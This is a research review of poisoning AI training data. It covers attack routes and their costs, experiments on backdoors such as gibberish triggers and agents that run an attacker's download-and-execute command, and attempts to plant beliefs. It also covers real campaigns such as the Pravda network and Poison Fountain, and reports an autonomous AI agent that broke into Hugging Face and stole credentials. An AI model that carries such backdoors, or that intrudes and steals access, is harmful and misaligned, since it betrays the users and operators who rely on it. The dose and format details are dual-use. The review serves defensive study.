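Graf and colleagues found that online adverts do not reach the training text, even though an advertiser can pay a network to place text on thousands of other people's sites without the owners seeing it first. A page usually contains only an empty space and a short program that fetches an advert when someone opens the page in a browser, and Common Crawl saves the page without running the program. Among more than a million advertising slots in its archive, 93% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advert.

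Some crawlers do run the programs on a page, so the team tried one on 10,000 pages. Most of the ad slots then filled, but 76% of them held an embedded page whose contents the browser keeps separate from the main page. Another 5.6% contained text, but it consisted of Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray code, none of it written by an advertiser. The study did not cover sponsored articles or adverts that a site's owner places directly. Those can be part of the page's ordinary text, so this protection might not apply to them.

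Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which may remove a planted comment. Graf and colleagues tested this by planting four kinds of poison in pages that had passed the filters, then having GPT-4o-mini rephrase the pages in the style of Wikipedia. Gibberish intended to make a model malfunction survived in 1.2% of documents, and text that repeated an instruction word for word survived in 1.0%. Claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3%.

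The fourth kind paired harmful answers with a trigger. After rewriting, the harmful content remained in 70% of documents but the trigger in only 6.7%. Rewriting therefore seems useful against backdoors that depend on an odd string of characters, but much less useful against propaganda, because a good paraphrase should preserve a text's claims. A trigger made of ordinary words, such as a company's name, might remain more often than the artificial triggers in this test.

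### Dataset hubs and code repositories

People upload packaged datasets to hubs such as Hugging Face for others to download. An attacker who uploads one doesn't have to wait for a crawler, and may avoid the filters that developers apply to web pages. The people who download it trust the contributor to be honest and the hub to keep the files unchanged.

Robotics developers depend heavily on this kind of sharing because recording demonstrations is slow. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) tested how much damage a dishonest contributor could do. They trained a small open model on 320 recorded demonstrations to make a robot arm pick up a Lego brick and place it on a black square. They then trained two other versions, adding one poisoned demonstration to the data for one and three to the data for the other. Each poisoned demonstration paired an instruction containing a trigger word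 with a recorded movement that sent the arm to a fixed position.

| Version of the model | Success without the trigger | Success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoned demonstrations | About 50% | 27.8% |
| One added | About 50% | 6.7% |
| Three added | About 50% | 0% |

The unfamiliar word also disrupted the clean model (top row), so poisoning accounts for only part of the drop from 50%. With one poisoned demonstration, the arm still moved in roughly the right way but usually failed to finish. With three, it went to the fixed position.

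Bühler and Schutera ran these tests on a physical robot, but with only one task and one model. They then considered a community collection on the robotics platform LeRobot, which has 481 datasets and about 22,900 recordings. Poisoning 1% of it, about the same share as in the three-demonstration test, would take around 230 recordings. An attacker could make these by altering existing recordings, without owning a robot. The figure of 230 is a projection, and the researchers leave open whether the attack would work on a collection of that size.

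Once a poisoned dataset is on a hub, other people may merge it into their own. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) examined 2,406 datasets and could identify links to other datasets for only 68 of them. Someone who discovers a bad upload may therefore be unable to tell which later datasets contain it. The damage is somewhat limited because most datasets have few users. In the same study, 73% had no more than ten downloads, so an attacker would do better to contribute to a popular collection than to start a new one.

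The account name on a dataset doesn't prove who controls it. *Model Namespace Reuse*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, shows that strangers could re-register abandoned account names on Hugging Face and put a new model at the old address. People look up models by name, just as they look up images by web address. Datasets on Hugging Face also sit under account names, so they may have the same weakness.

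An uploaded dataset can also be used to attack the hub that hosts it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a break-in that July in which a malicious dataset ran code on the company's servers when they processed it. The attacker, an autonomous AI agent system, then reached internal datasets and stole login credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that the attacker had altered public datasets or models, so this is not a known case of data poisoning. But a similar intruder with enough access could change a trusted dataset without the maintainer's involvement.

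Code repositories are exposed to hostile content in much the same way as dataset hubs. *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (2025) points out that developers often train code models on material from GitHub and Stack Overflow, where an attacker can present hostile code as a legitimate project.

*MalTotal* (2026) scanned about 120,000 GitHub repositories and, after manual review, confirmed 564 malicious ones that nobody had previously identified. They included programs that steal login details, hidden cryptocurrency miners and deceptive copies of other people's projects. The count excludes 487 repositories whose descriptions presented them as security research, testing tools or malware collections. The attackers were probably targeting people who would run the code, and the scan does not show that any developer trained a model on it. Still, developers can't assume code is safe just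 because it has stayed on a major platform.

### Comparing the routes

In the table, "simulated" means that researchers worked on private copies, and "estimated" means that they calculated a result from records of real activity.

| Route | Access needed | Cost to the attacker | Visibility | Who could close it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapsed domain in a list of links | Ability to buy the domain | $60 a year for 0.01% of two large image datasets, at 2023 prices | Low, because the list itself does not change | Dataset maintainers who publish hashes and developers who check them | Prices and downloads measured; effect on a model simulated |
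| Wikipedia edit timed to a snapshot | Ability to edit | No fee, but repeated attempts | Public, though volunteers may undo it after the snapshot | Wikimedia | Estimated |
| Lasting Wikipedia edit | Ability to edit, and a source for the claim | Volunteers' time | Public, but it looks legitimate | Wikipedia's editors, case by case | Real edits; influence tested on small models |
| Comments on other sites | Ability to post | About 6,300 posted comments for 250 documents | Public, but scattered over many sites | Site owners, makers of comment software, and developers who strip out comments | Comment sections counted; survival simulated |
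| Advertisements placed by a network | An advertising budget | The price of the adverts | Public | Already closed in practice, because crawlers don't capture the text | Measured on real pages |
| Upload to a dataset hub | An account | About 230 altered recordings for one robotics collection | Public, but later copies are hard to trace | Hubs, maintainers of collections, and developers | Lab test on one robot; the number for the collection is a projection |
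| Code repository | An account | No published estimate | Public, but malicious code can go unnoticed | Hosting platforms and developers | Malicious repositories found; no evidence that models trained on them |

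## Estimating how much poison is needed and what it does

The estimate that an attacker would have to post about 6,300 comments assumes that 250 poison documents are enough to create a backdoor. The figure of 250 comes from experiments in which fairly small models learned to produce gibberish. Attacks with more harmful aims have usually needed much more poison, and some have failed.

### Why the number of documents can matter more than their share

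Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. That would make larger models harder to poison, because they train on more text. Under a common rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling, developers make the best use of a computing budget by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, an attack that requires 0.1% of the data would need 12 million tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 million for one with 13 billion. The same attack would need almost 24 billion tokens for Beam's training set of 23.8 trillion.

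Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested a different assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, that an attacker needs about the same number of poison documents however large the corpus is. The number likely stays nearly constant because clean data rarely contradicts a backdoor. A model learns from the poison documents what comes after the trigger. If the trigger almost never appears elsewhere, the model learns nothing different from the clean documents, so adding more of them makes the poison rarer without cancelling its effect. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which may offset some of the dilution.

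*Poisoning the Genome* (2026), a study of models trained on DNA sequences, fits this explanation. The researchers implanted backdoors in two models by making poisoned sequences less than 1% of the training data. One backdoor never worked in one of the models, because its trigger ended in a token that was among the most common in the clean data. The model had already seen that token followed by many other tokens, and the poison couldn't outweigh them.

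### The 250-document experiments

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and the standard corpus for each had 20 tokens per parameter. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount, to test the effect of the amount of clean data at a fixed model size. The corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each contained 100, 250 or 500 poison documents at random positions, and the team trained every combination of model size, corpus size and poison count three times.

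The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. Gibberish is fairly harmless, but researchers can measure it during pretraining. They can't measure a backdoor that switches off refusals that early, because a model doesn't refuse anything until post-training.

The team had each model continue 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. Loosely, a perplexity of 100 means the average token had a 1% chance of coming next. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

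No model learned the backdoor from 100 documents. With 250, models of every size learned it, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The poison documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest corpus was tiny:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poison tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The table applies the same calculation to the other corpora.

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents |
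|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, half the standard data | 6 billion | 0.007% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The attack worked in both cases, although the share in the bottom row is about one forty-third of the share in the top row. If anything, it was weakest in the smallest model. In charts published by Anthropic, perplexity rises by about 240 in the 600-million-parameter model and by roughly 400 to 500 in the larger ones. The output of the 7-billion and 13-billion models started to break down after they had trained on about 100 to 125 poison documents, whether the corpus contained 250 or 500, which may be why 100 documents were not enough.

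The team then tried another behaviour on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its pretraining from the halfway point, adding poison documents that switched from English to German after a trigger. Poisoning rates ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but attack success again depended mainly on how many poison documents the model saw. When many of them were in the same batch (the group of texts a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters), the model needed more of them. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn a backdoor.

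Anthropic argues that the result helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the corpus, and someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could just make it longer. But if the attack requires many separate adjustments to the model, one very long page might not have the same effect as 250 ordinary ones, which the experiments didn't test.

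### Fine-tuning and further clean training

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The model still refused nearly all harmful requests without the trigger.

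They also fitted a formula to the Llama results, in which *n* is the number of training examples and *β* the number of poisoned ones:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

As *β* grows, the exponent approaches zero and the success rate approaches 86%. The size of the dataset has very little effect. According to the formula, if the dataset grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000, an attacker would need only three or four more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate. This is why the number needed is called "near-constant", although the researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

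The training settings had a larger effect than the size of the dataset. When the team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, the attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. But on the smallest dataset, changing the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, changed the number needed from 20 to 90. A single number such as 250 therefore can't be a safety threshold for every developer.

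Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In the Llama experiments, attack success fell almost to zero when all the poison came first and 100,000 clean examples followed. The Pythia backdoor faded more slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining, and the speed depended on how the team had mixed in the poison. In one test, clean training also stopped the model from reacting to strings that merely resembled the trigger, which would make the backdoor harder to find by accident.

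Finally, the team imitated the alignment stage of post-training with examples in which a model answered German questions in English. About 100 of these reduced attack success to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the full set reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. This test favoured the defender because the clean examples taught the opposite of the backdoor. Safety training may similarly oppose a backdoor that switches off refusals, but a developer would have no reason to include examples that oppose a behaviour nobody suspects.

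### Whether poison survives post-training

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) is the main earlier test of this question. Zhang, Rando and colleagues pretrained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, or 100 million, were poison. They then used standard methods and clean data to train the models to be helpful and safe, and compared them with unpoisoned models trained the same way.

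Three of the four attacks survived. Models with a gibberish backdoor produced nonsense after the trigger for up to 100% of prompts. Models backdoored to reveal their instructions leaked more text than clean models did under a hand-written attack, except at the smallest model size. An attack without a trigger made models favour chosen products and false facts. The fourth attack was meant to make models comply with harmful requests, but it had no measurable effect on compliance after safety training. Its trigger still had an unintended effect, as the poisoned models often responded to it with garbled text.

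The team tested smaller amounts of poison only for the gibberish attack, which still clearly survived at 0.001%, or 1 million tokens. Because all the models trained on the same amount of text, the study couldn't show whether the absolute amount of poison or its share of the data mattered. It also left open whether larger models are more vulnerable, since they were more prone to revealing their instructions but the other attacks showed no clear pattern.

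### Agents that run an attacker's command

An agent that works in a computer's command line can do far more damage than a chatbot that produces gibberish, because the computer carries out what the model writes. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poison in pretraining alone could make such an agent run an attacker's command. The command downloaded a script from the attacker's web address and ran it. An attacker could rewrite that script at any time, so a backdoor planted years earlier could serve a new purpose.

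The team trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, with 0.1% poison. It then turned them into agents in three clean stages: about 144,000 example conversations and tasks, 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task repeatedly and training strengthens whatever succeeds.)

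One kind of trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page or support ticket. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which the company's staff would supply while working. The table shows how often the finished agents produced the command, averaged over three training runs. "In 32 tries" means that at least one of 32 attempts at the same request produced the command.

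| Model size | Ordinary path, in 32 tries | Ordinary path, per try | Rare string, in 32 tries | Rare string, per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the 32-try figures because a deployed agent may encounter a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That emphasis is reasonable for a common file path. For a string that the agent encounters once, the 1.8% per-try figure is more relevant.

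The gap between 92.7% and 10.5% probably comes partly from the requests in which the triggers appeared. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is a normal step. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, such as checking files or logs, and the team had excluded tasks that involved downloading or installing anything. The attacker's command therefore suited the setup requests much better. Testing each trigger in the same set of requests would show how much of the gap this difference explains.

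The controls support the claim that the poison caused the behaviour. Unpoisoned models never produced the command, which is unsurprising because it contained an address they had never seen. The finished poisoned agents provide stronger evidence. They never produced the command on a standard set of 300 command-line requests, and produced it in at most 0.06% of tries when the team removed the rare string from its test tasks. General ability was also unaffected, with the 4-billion-parameter models averaging 58.5% on standard benchmarks with poison and 58.3% without. However, the team reports no test of the software set-up requests without the company's name, so it is unclear whether another company's file path would also have triggered the command.

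The form of the poison made a large difference. Some documents were imitation conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. Others resembled technical notes or manuals and stated in ordinary prose that the command belonged with the trigger. With the file-path trigger, the largest model produced the command for 92.7% of requests after training on the prose and 3.2% after training on the conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way more easily than something the model has learned as a fact. Technical prose is also harder for defenders to filter out than a chat transcript on a web page.

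The main experiments used roughly 240 times as much poison as the gibberish experiments by Souly and colleagues, which used 420,000 tokens. The dose was 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens in about 500,000 documents. The team also tried 0.0005%, which is 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents. With that smaller dose and the rare string as the trigger, the largest agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries for 1.4% of requests, and in 0.07% of individual tries. This comes from one training run, and a dose twenty times as large gave a slightly lower result, so the exact figure means little. Without the trigger, the agent never produced the command on those tasks.

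Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents, in five runs across all three model sizes. None of the finished agents produced the command. This limits how far the figure of 250 applies, but it doesn't contradict the original result, because the tests differed. The agents had to reproduce an exact command after extensive post-training, whereas Souly and colleagues looked for gibberish straight after pretraining. Hu and colleagues' documents were also shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained about an eighth as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250.

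Even within this study, the number of poisoned documents didn't reliably predict the outcome. With the rare string as the trigger and 50,000 poisoned documents, the success rate in 32 tries was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The poisoning rate doesn't explain this pattern either, since it fell steadily from the smallest model to the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, and results from repeated runs of the main experiment varied widely, from 24.4% to 83.5% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger.

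### Attacks on what a model believes

In a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues tested whether planted medical misinformation changes a model's output. They simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular public training dataset, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where members of the team work. They replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with false claims about vaccines. The claims came from 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%, according to a passage from the study quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.

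TechSpot uses a different measure, reporting that more than 7% of the model's answers at this dose contained incorrect information. That figure is a total, so it probably includes some errors that an unpoisoned model would also have made. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes that the model's scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same, so ordinary testing would have missed the change.

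Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. That is twenty times as many articles for twenty times as much data, so they assumed that the attack's success depends on the poison's share of the training data. If it depends on the number of poisoned articles instead, 2,000 might be enough. The share might matter more for beliefs than for backdoors, because clean text about vaccines contradicts the poison, while clean text hardly ever mentions a rare trigger.

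Graf and colleagues pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text, using about 40 tokens per parameter. The poison favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, and made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of tokens. They then gave each model pairs of sentences that were identical except that the company names were swapped, and recorded how often it assigned the attacker's version a higher probability. An unpoisoned model did so for a little over 50% of pairs.

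The poisoning rate was the same for models of different sizes, so larger models received more poison. Graf and colleagues' figures therefore make it possible to compare models that received similar amounts of poison in very different amounts of clean text, though they don't make this comparison themselves. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, over an unpoisoned model of the same size.

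| Poison tokens, approximately | Smaller model, higher poisoning rate | Larger model, lower poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 million | 65 million parameters at 0.01%: +9.5 | 709 million at 0.001%: +11.1 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 million | 150 million at 0.01%: +16.0 | 1.3 billion at 0.001%: +11.2 |
| 3 million | 65 million at 0.1%: +18.6 | 709 million at 0.01%: +17.6 |
| 5 to 6 million | 150 million at 0.1%: +20.1 | 1.3 billion at 0.01%: +18.7 |

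In three of the four rows, a tenfold difference in poisoning rate changes the result by less than two points. The amount of poison therefore seems to matter more than its share of the training data for simple preferences too, at least before post-training. This evidence is only suggestive, because the larger models may learn more from each example and the effect seems to level off at around 20 points. Web text may also contain few direct comparisons of the two companies, so the results could differ for a widely discussed subject such as vaccine safety.

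Most of the effect disappeared when Graf and colleagues used clean data to train the models to follow instructions. The next table shows the increases at a poisoning rate of 0.1%.

| Parameters | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

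The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. These figures are for poison written as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which would look odd in a comment section. When the researchers removed the user and assistant labels so that the poison read more like an ordinary comment, the effect in the largest model disappeared, falling from +18.2 to −0.3.

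### Why the effect grows in one study and fades in another

Larger models kept more of the poisoned behaviour after post-training in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but less in Graf and colleagues'. The two studies differ in too many ways to establish which trend to expect in a very large model.

The two studies' ranges of model size hardly overlap. Graf and colleagues' largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, is smaller than the middle one in the agent study. Nearly all the fading happened between 65 million and 709 million parameters. Between 709 million and 1.3 billion, the remaining effect rose slightly at all three poisoning rates, though the differences are small enough to be noise. Both trends could therefore be real, with the effect shrinking with size among very small models and growing with size among larger ones.

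The attackers' aims also differ. The agents had to learn one fixed command for one kind of situation, and nothing in their clean training contradicted it. A preference between two companies is easier to disturb because chat training tends to teach balanced answers about which product is better. Larger models may learn this more thoroughly. But Zhang and colleagues found that preferences survived post-training in models with up to 7 billion parameters, so this can't be the whole explanation.

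The amount of poison is a less likely cause. At the 0.1% rate, every model in the agent study received 100 million poison tokens, while Graf and colleagues' models received between about 3 million and 52 million. But Graf and colleagues' larger models received the most poison and kept the least of its effect. The variety of the poison may matter more than the amount. Graf and colleagues used only 40 short passages for each pair of companies, so at the highest dose the largest model must have seen each passage thousands of times. Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 different documents, deliberately varied in subject and style so that the behaviour would carry over to new situations. A large model may memorise a passage it sees thousands of times without learning a general preference from it.

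The studies also measured different things. One recorded what agents wrote and counted a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. The other compared the probabilities of two prepared sentences, which can reveal a slight preference that might never appear in an answer. Allowing 32 attempts inflates the agent figures but doesn't create the upward trend, because the success rate per attempt also rose, from 0.7% to 50.9%.

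An experiment that applied both kinds of poison to the same models, with the same post-training and equally varied documents, could separate these explanations. Until someone runs one, it would be unwise to assume that size protects a model, because the evidence for fading comes from very small models and a weak form of attack.

### What these experiments leave untested at frontier scale

The largest model that any of these teams pretrained on poisoned data had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. Beam's corpus is about 90 times that size. If 250 documents were enough to poison a model trained on Beam's corpus, they would make up less than 0.000002% of its tokens. The results so far show no point at which a fixed number of documents stops working for gibberish attacks, but Anthropic says it is unclear how far the pattern continues as models grow.

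These experiments also leave out parts of how frontier developers train their models. Hu and colleagues note that many developers add a midtraining stage, and that its effect on poison is unknown. It could weaken a backdoor, as further clean training did in the Pythia tests, or strengthen one if the data the developer selects for this stage includes some of the poison. Leading companies also spend much longer on post-training than the few hours of reinforcement learning in the agent study.

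The behaviours in these studies were simple to describe in a document and to score: gibberish, a change of language, a preferred brand and a fixed command. A more worrying backdoor would make a coding assistant add a different, subtle security flaw to each program it works on. Hu and colleagues did not show that pretraining poison can produce such a backdoor, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

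Attackers may also be able to hide what the poison teaches. In *Winter Soldier* (2026), Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues showed that a language model can learn a chosen response to a secret prompt even if the response never appears in its training data. They used an optimisation method to find texts that push the model towards the response indirectly. They present this partly as a way for dataset owners to prove that a developer trained on their data. If an attacker used it, any filter that searches the corpus for the unwanted behaviour itself would miss the poison.

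The experiments also placed the poison directly in the corpus, so the results don't account for the low probability that an outsider's poison would be included.

Companies that train frontier models could fill several of these gaps themselves. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers put harmless backdoors into their own large training runs, at several poisoning rates, and check which ones remain at the end. This would test real models with real post-training at little extra cost, and the developer would know which backdoors to look for.

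## Judging who is poisoning public data now and with what effect

Governments, opponents of AI and people protecting their own work publish material that they hope will affect AI systems. Their intentions are often clear, and chatbots sometimes repeat what they publish. It is much harder to find evidence that any of this material has changed a deployed model through training, partly because an assistant that finds a false claim in a web search can give the same answer as a model that learned the claim in training.

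### The Pravda network

The best-documented case is Pravda, a network of websites that spreads pro-Russian material in many languages. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model whose developers excluded the network's sites from its training data. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites copy their articles from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, and the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that it seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at people. Researchers now call this tactic "LLM grooming".

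NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested whether the tactic was working. It asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false narratives that Pravda sites had spread between April 2022 and February 2025, according to UNITED24 Media. NewsGuard put each narrative to every chatbot in three styles of question, which produced 450 responses. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The chatbots identified the claim as disinformation in 48.2% of responses and gave inconclusive answers in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

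Seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles as sources, which suggests that they found the articles through web search. The audit did not test whether any model had learned the claims in training.

Seven months later, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) proposed data voids as a different explanation. A data void is a topic on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever else exists. The team asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, running each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 responses, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four responses cited a Pravda site in support of a false claim.

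All 34 citations came from narrow questions. NewsGuard's questions produced 14, and questions the team had modelled closely on obscure Pravda stories produced the other 20. Three questions about widely debunked claims produced none. Some of NewsGuard's questions also no longer produced Pravda citations. For example, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), an appendix to the study, lists none for the question of whether Ukraine's president had banned the platform Truth Social.

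Alyukov and colleagues also criticised NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions and its scoring rules, and for using questions designed to get past safety filters. These choices probably explain part of the gap between 33% and 5%. The chatbots also differed, and 13 questions are too few to establish a general rate.

Data voids are a good explanation for the citations, but they don't rule out manipulation. The team reasoned that successful grooming would show up across all kinds of question, but an operator who floods the web is most likely to succeed where nobody else has written anything. The team also acknowledges that someone can create a void on purpose. Riddle, a site that publishes analysis of Russia, likewise finds the two sets of results compatible.

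### Why audits give such different rates

Four projects from 2026 tested newer models, and two of them (Demos's study and Greene and Shapiro's) collected far more responses:

- NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard of six chatbots, using recent falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran.
- Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, summarises a study by the think tank Demos of how five models handled claims from one Russian influence operation under sanctions.
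- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models on topics chosen because mainstream outlets had barely covered them.
- Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, report on five models and 6,000 questions, generated automatically from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine.

| Audit | Responses | Result |
|---|---|---|
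| Sadeghi and Blachez | 450 | 33% repeated the false claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 | 5% supported it |
| NPR | 180 | About a quarter failed to debunk it fully |
| Miller | 3,000 | 16.6% served the operation's aim; another 30.9% discussed its claims without flagging the source |
| GDI | 256 | About 70% repeated the claim, with or without a warning |
| Greene and Shapiro | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% matched Kremlin narratives, even when the question came from propaganda |

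The choice of questions accounts for much of the spread. GDI looked for data voids, while Greene and Shapiro included questions an ordinary reader might ask about the war and found even lower rates for those. The scoring also differs, since GDI's 70% includes answers that named the Russian source and cast doubt on it. Mistral Large presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it (roughly 34% of all its answers), and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28% (roughly 20% of all its answers).

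For most users, Greene and Shapiro's figure is the better guide, but GDI's is more relevant to an analyst who asks whether Russian troops have taken an obscure village. Chatbots should also be compared with what people would use instead. NPR found that the chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, although the AI summaries above those results did worse than the links.

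GDI then tried blocking 191 sites from Claude's searches. Blocking reduced the number of matched answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the claim changed little (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). The sample is too small to show that blocking doesn't work, but the same claims may reach the model through other sites.

### What governments intend and what reaches training data

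Leaked documents give the clearest view of intent. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under US, UK and EU sanctions. The files contain plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and sham think tanks, meant to shape what people believe and what chatbots present as true. A plan for Germany set a target of "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles, though the agency may not have meant training in the technical sense. Such plans are also written to win funding, and Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

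Besides the Russian efforts, an Israeli-funded think tank publishes AI-written essays so that chatbots will pick them up, according to *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* (Gault, 2026).

Some of this material could enter training data through sites that developers trust. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors regularly used Pravda sites as sources. A developer who blocks the network would still collect the Wikipedia articles that cite it.

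The strongest evidence of government influence through training concerns ordinary state media, mostly Chinese. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl. They found 3.1 million documents in the corpus that shared long sequences of words with those articles. These made up 1.64% of the total and were about 41 times as numerous as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned a given political leader or institution, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most had spread to other parts of the web.

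The team next tested whether commercial models had been trained on this material. They gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. Messing, a member of the team, later found substantially higher rates in newer models.

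To measure the effect, the researchers further pretrained Llama 2, an open model, on different kinds of Chinese text. After it was trained on 6,400 state-scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Other state media and general Chinese web text had weaker effects. The same articles would probably have a smaller effect in a full training corpus, because Llama 2's earlier training included little Chinese and the articles were concentrated at the end of training.

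Commercial models showed a similar pattern. When the team asked them the same questions about China in both languages, human raters found the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons, according to the study's companion site, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. Chinese text written without state involvement could explain some of that difference, and Waight and colleagues say that none of their evidence is decisive on its own. Together, though, their studies are good evidence that state media has changed the output of deployed models.

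They believe this influence has so far been unintentional. It shows that a government can affect foreign models just by publishing a lot of freely available text, although without intent this isn't data poisoning. Now that the effect is publicly known, other governments have a reason to try it deliberately.

### Opponents of AI

Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, openly tries to corrupt AI training data. It gives website owners links to hide in their pages, and crawlers that follow the links collect code containing logic errors and other bugs. The project says on its website that it wants "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). A source told the technology site The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

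The project promises to supply a "practically endless stream" of poison, but that doesn't show how much of it developers train on. When the project launched, Landymore wrote that it was unclear how many sites would join and whether AI companies could easily filter the material out. The laboratory results on backdoors don't transfer well to this kind of sabotage, because training data also contains an enormous amount of working code that counteracts the buggy code. Damaging a model's general coding ability would probably require far more than a few hundred documents.

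The Reddit community r/poisonai has produced a more visible result. It started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026). Members post absurd falsehoods in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. In June, the search engine DuckDuckGo showed users an AI summary saying that President Trump had died of rabies, a claim the community had invented. The answer has since been corrected. Reddit took no action against the group because, a spokesperson said, "it is clearly satire".

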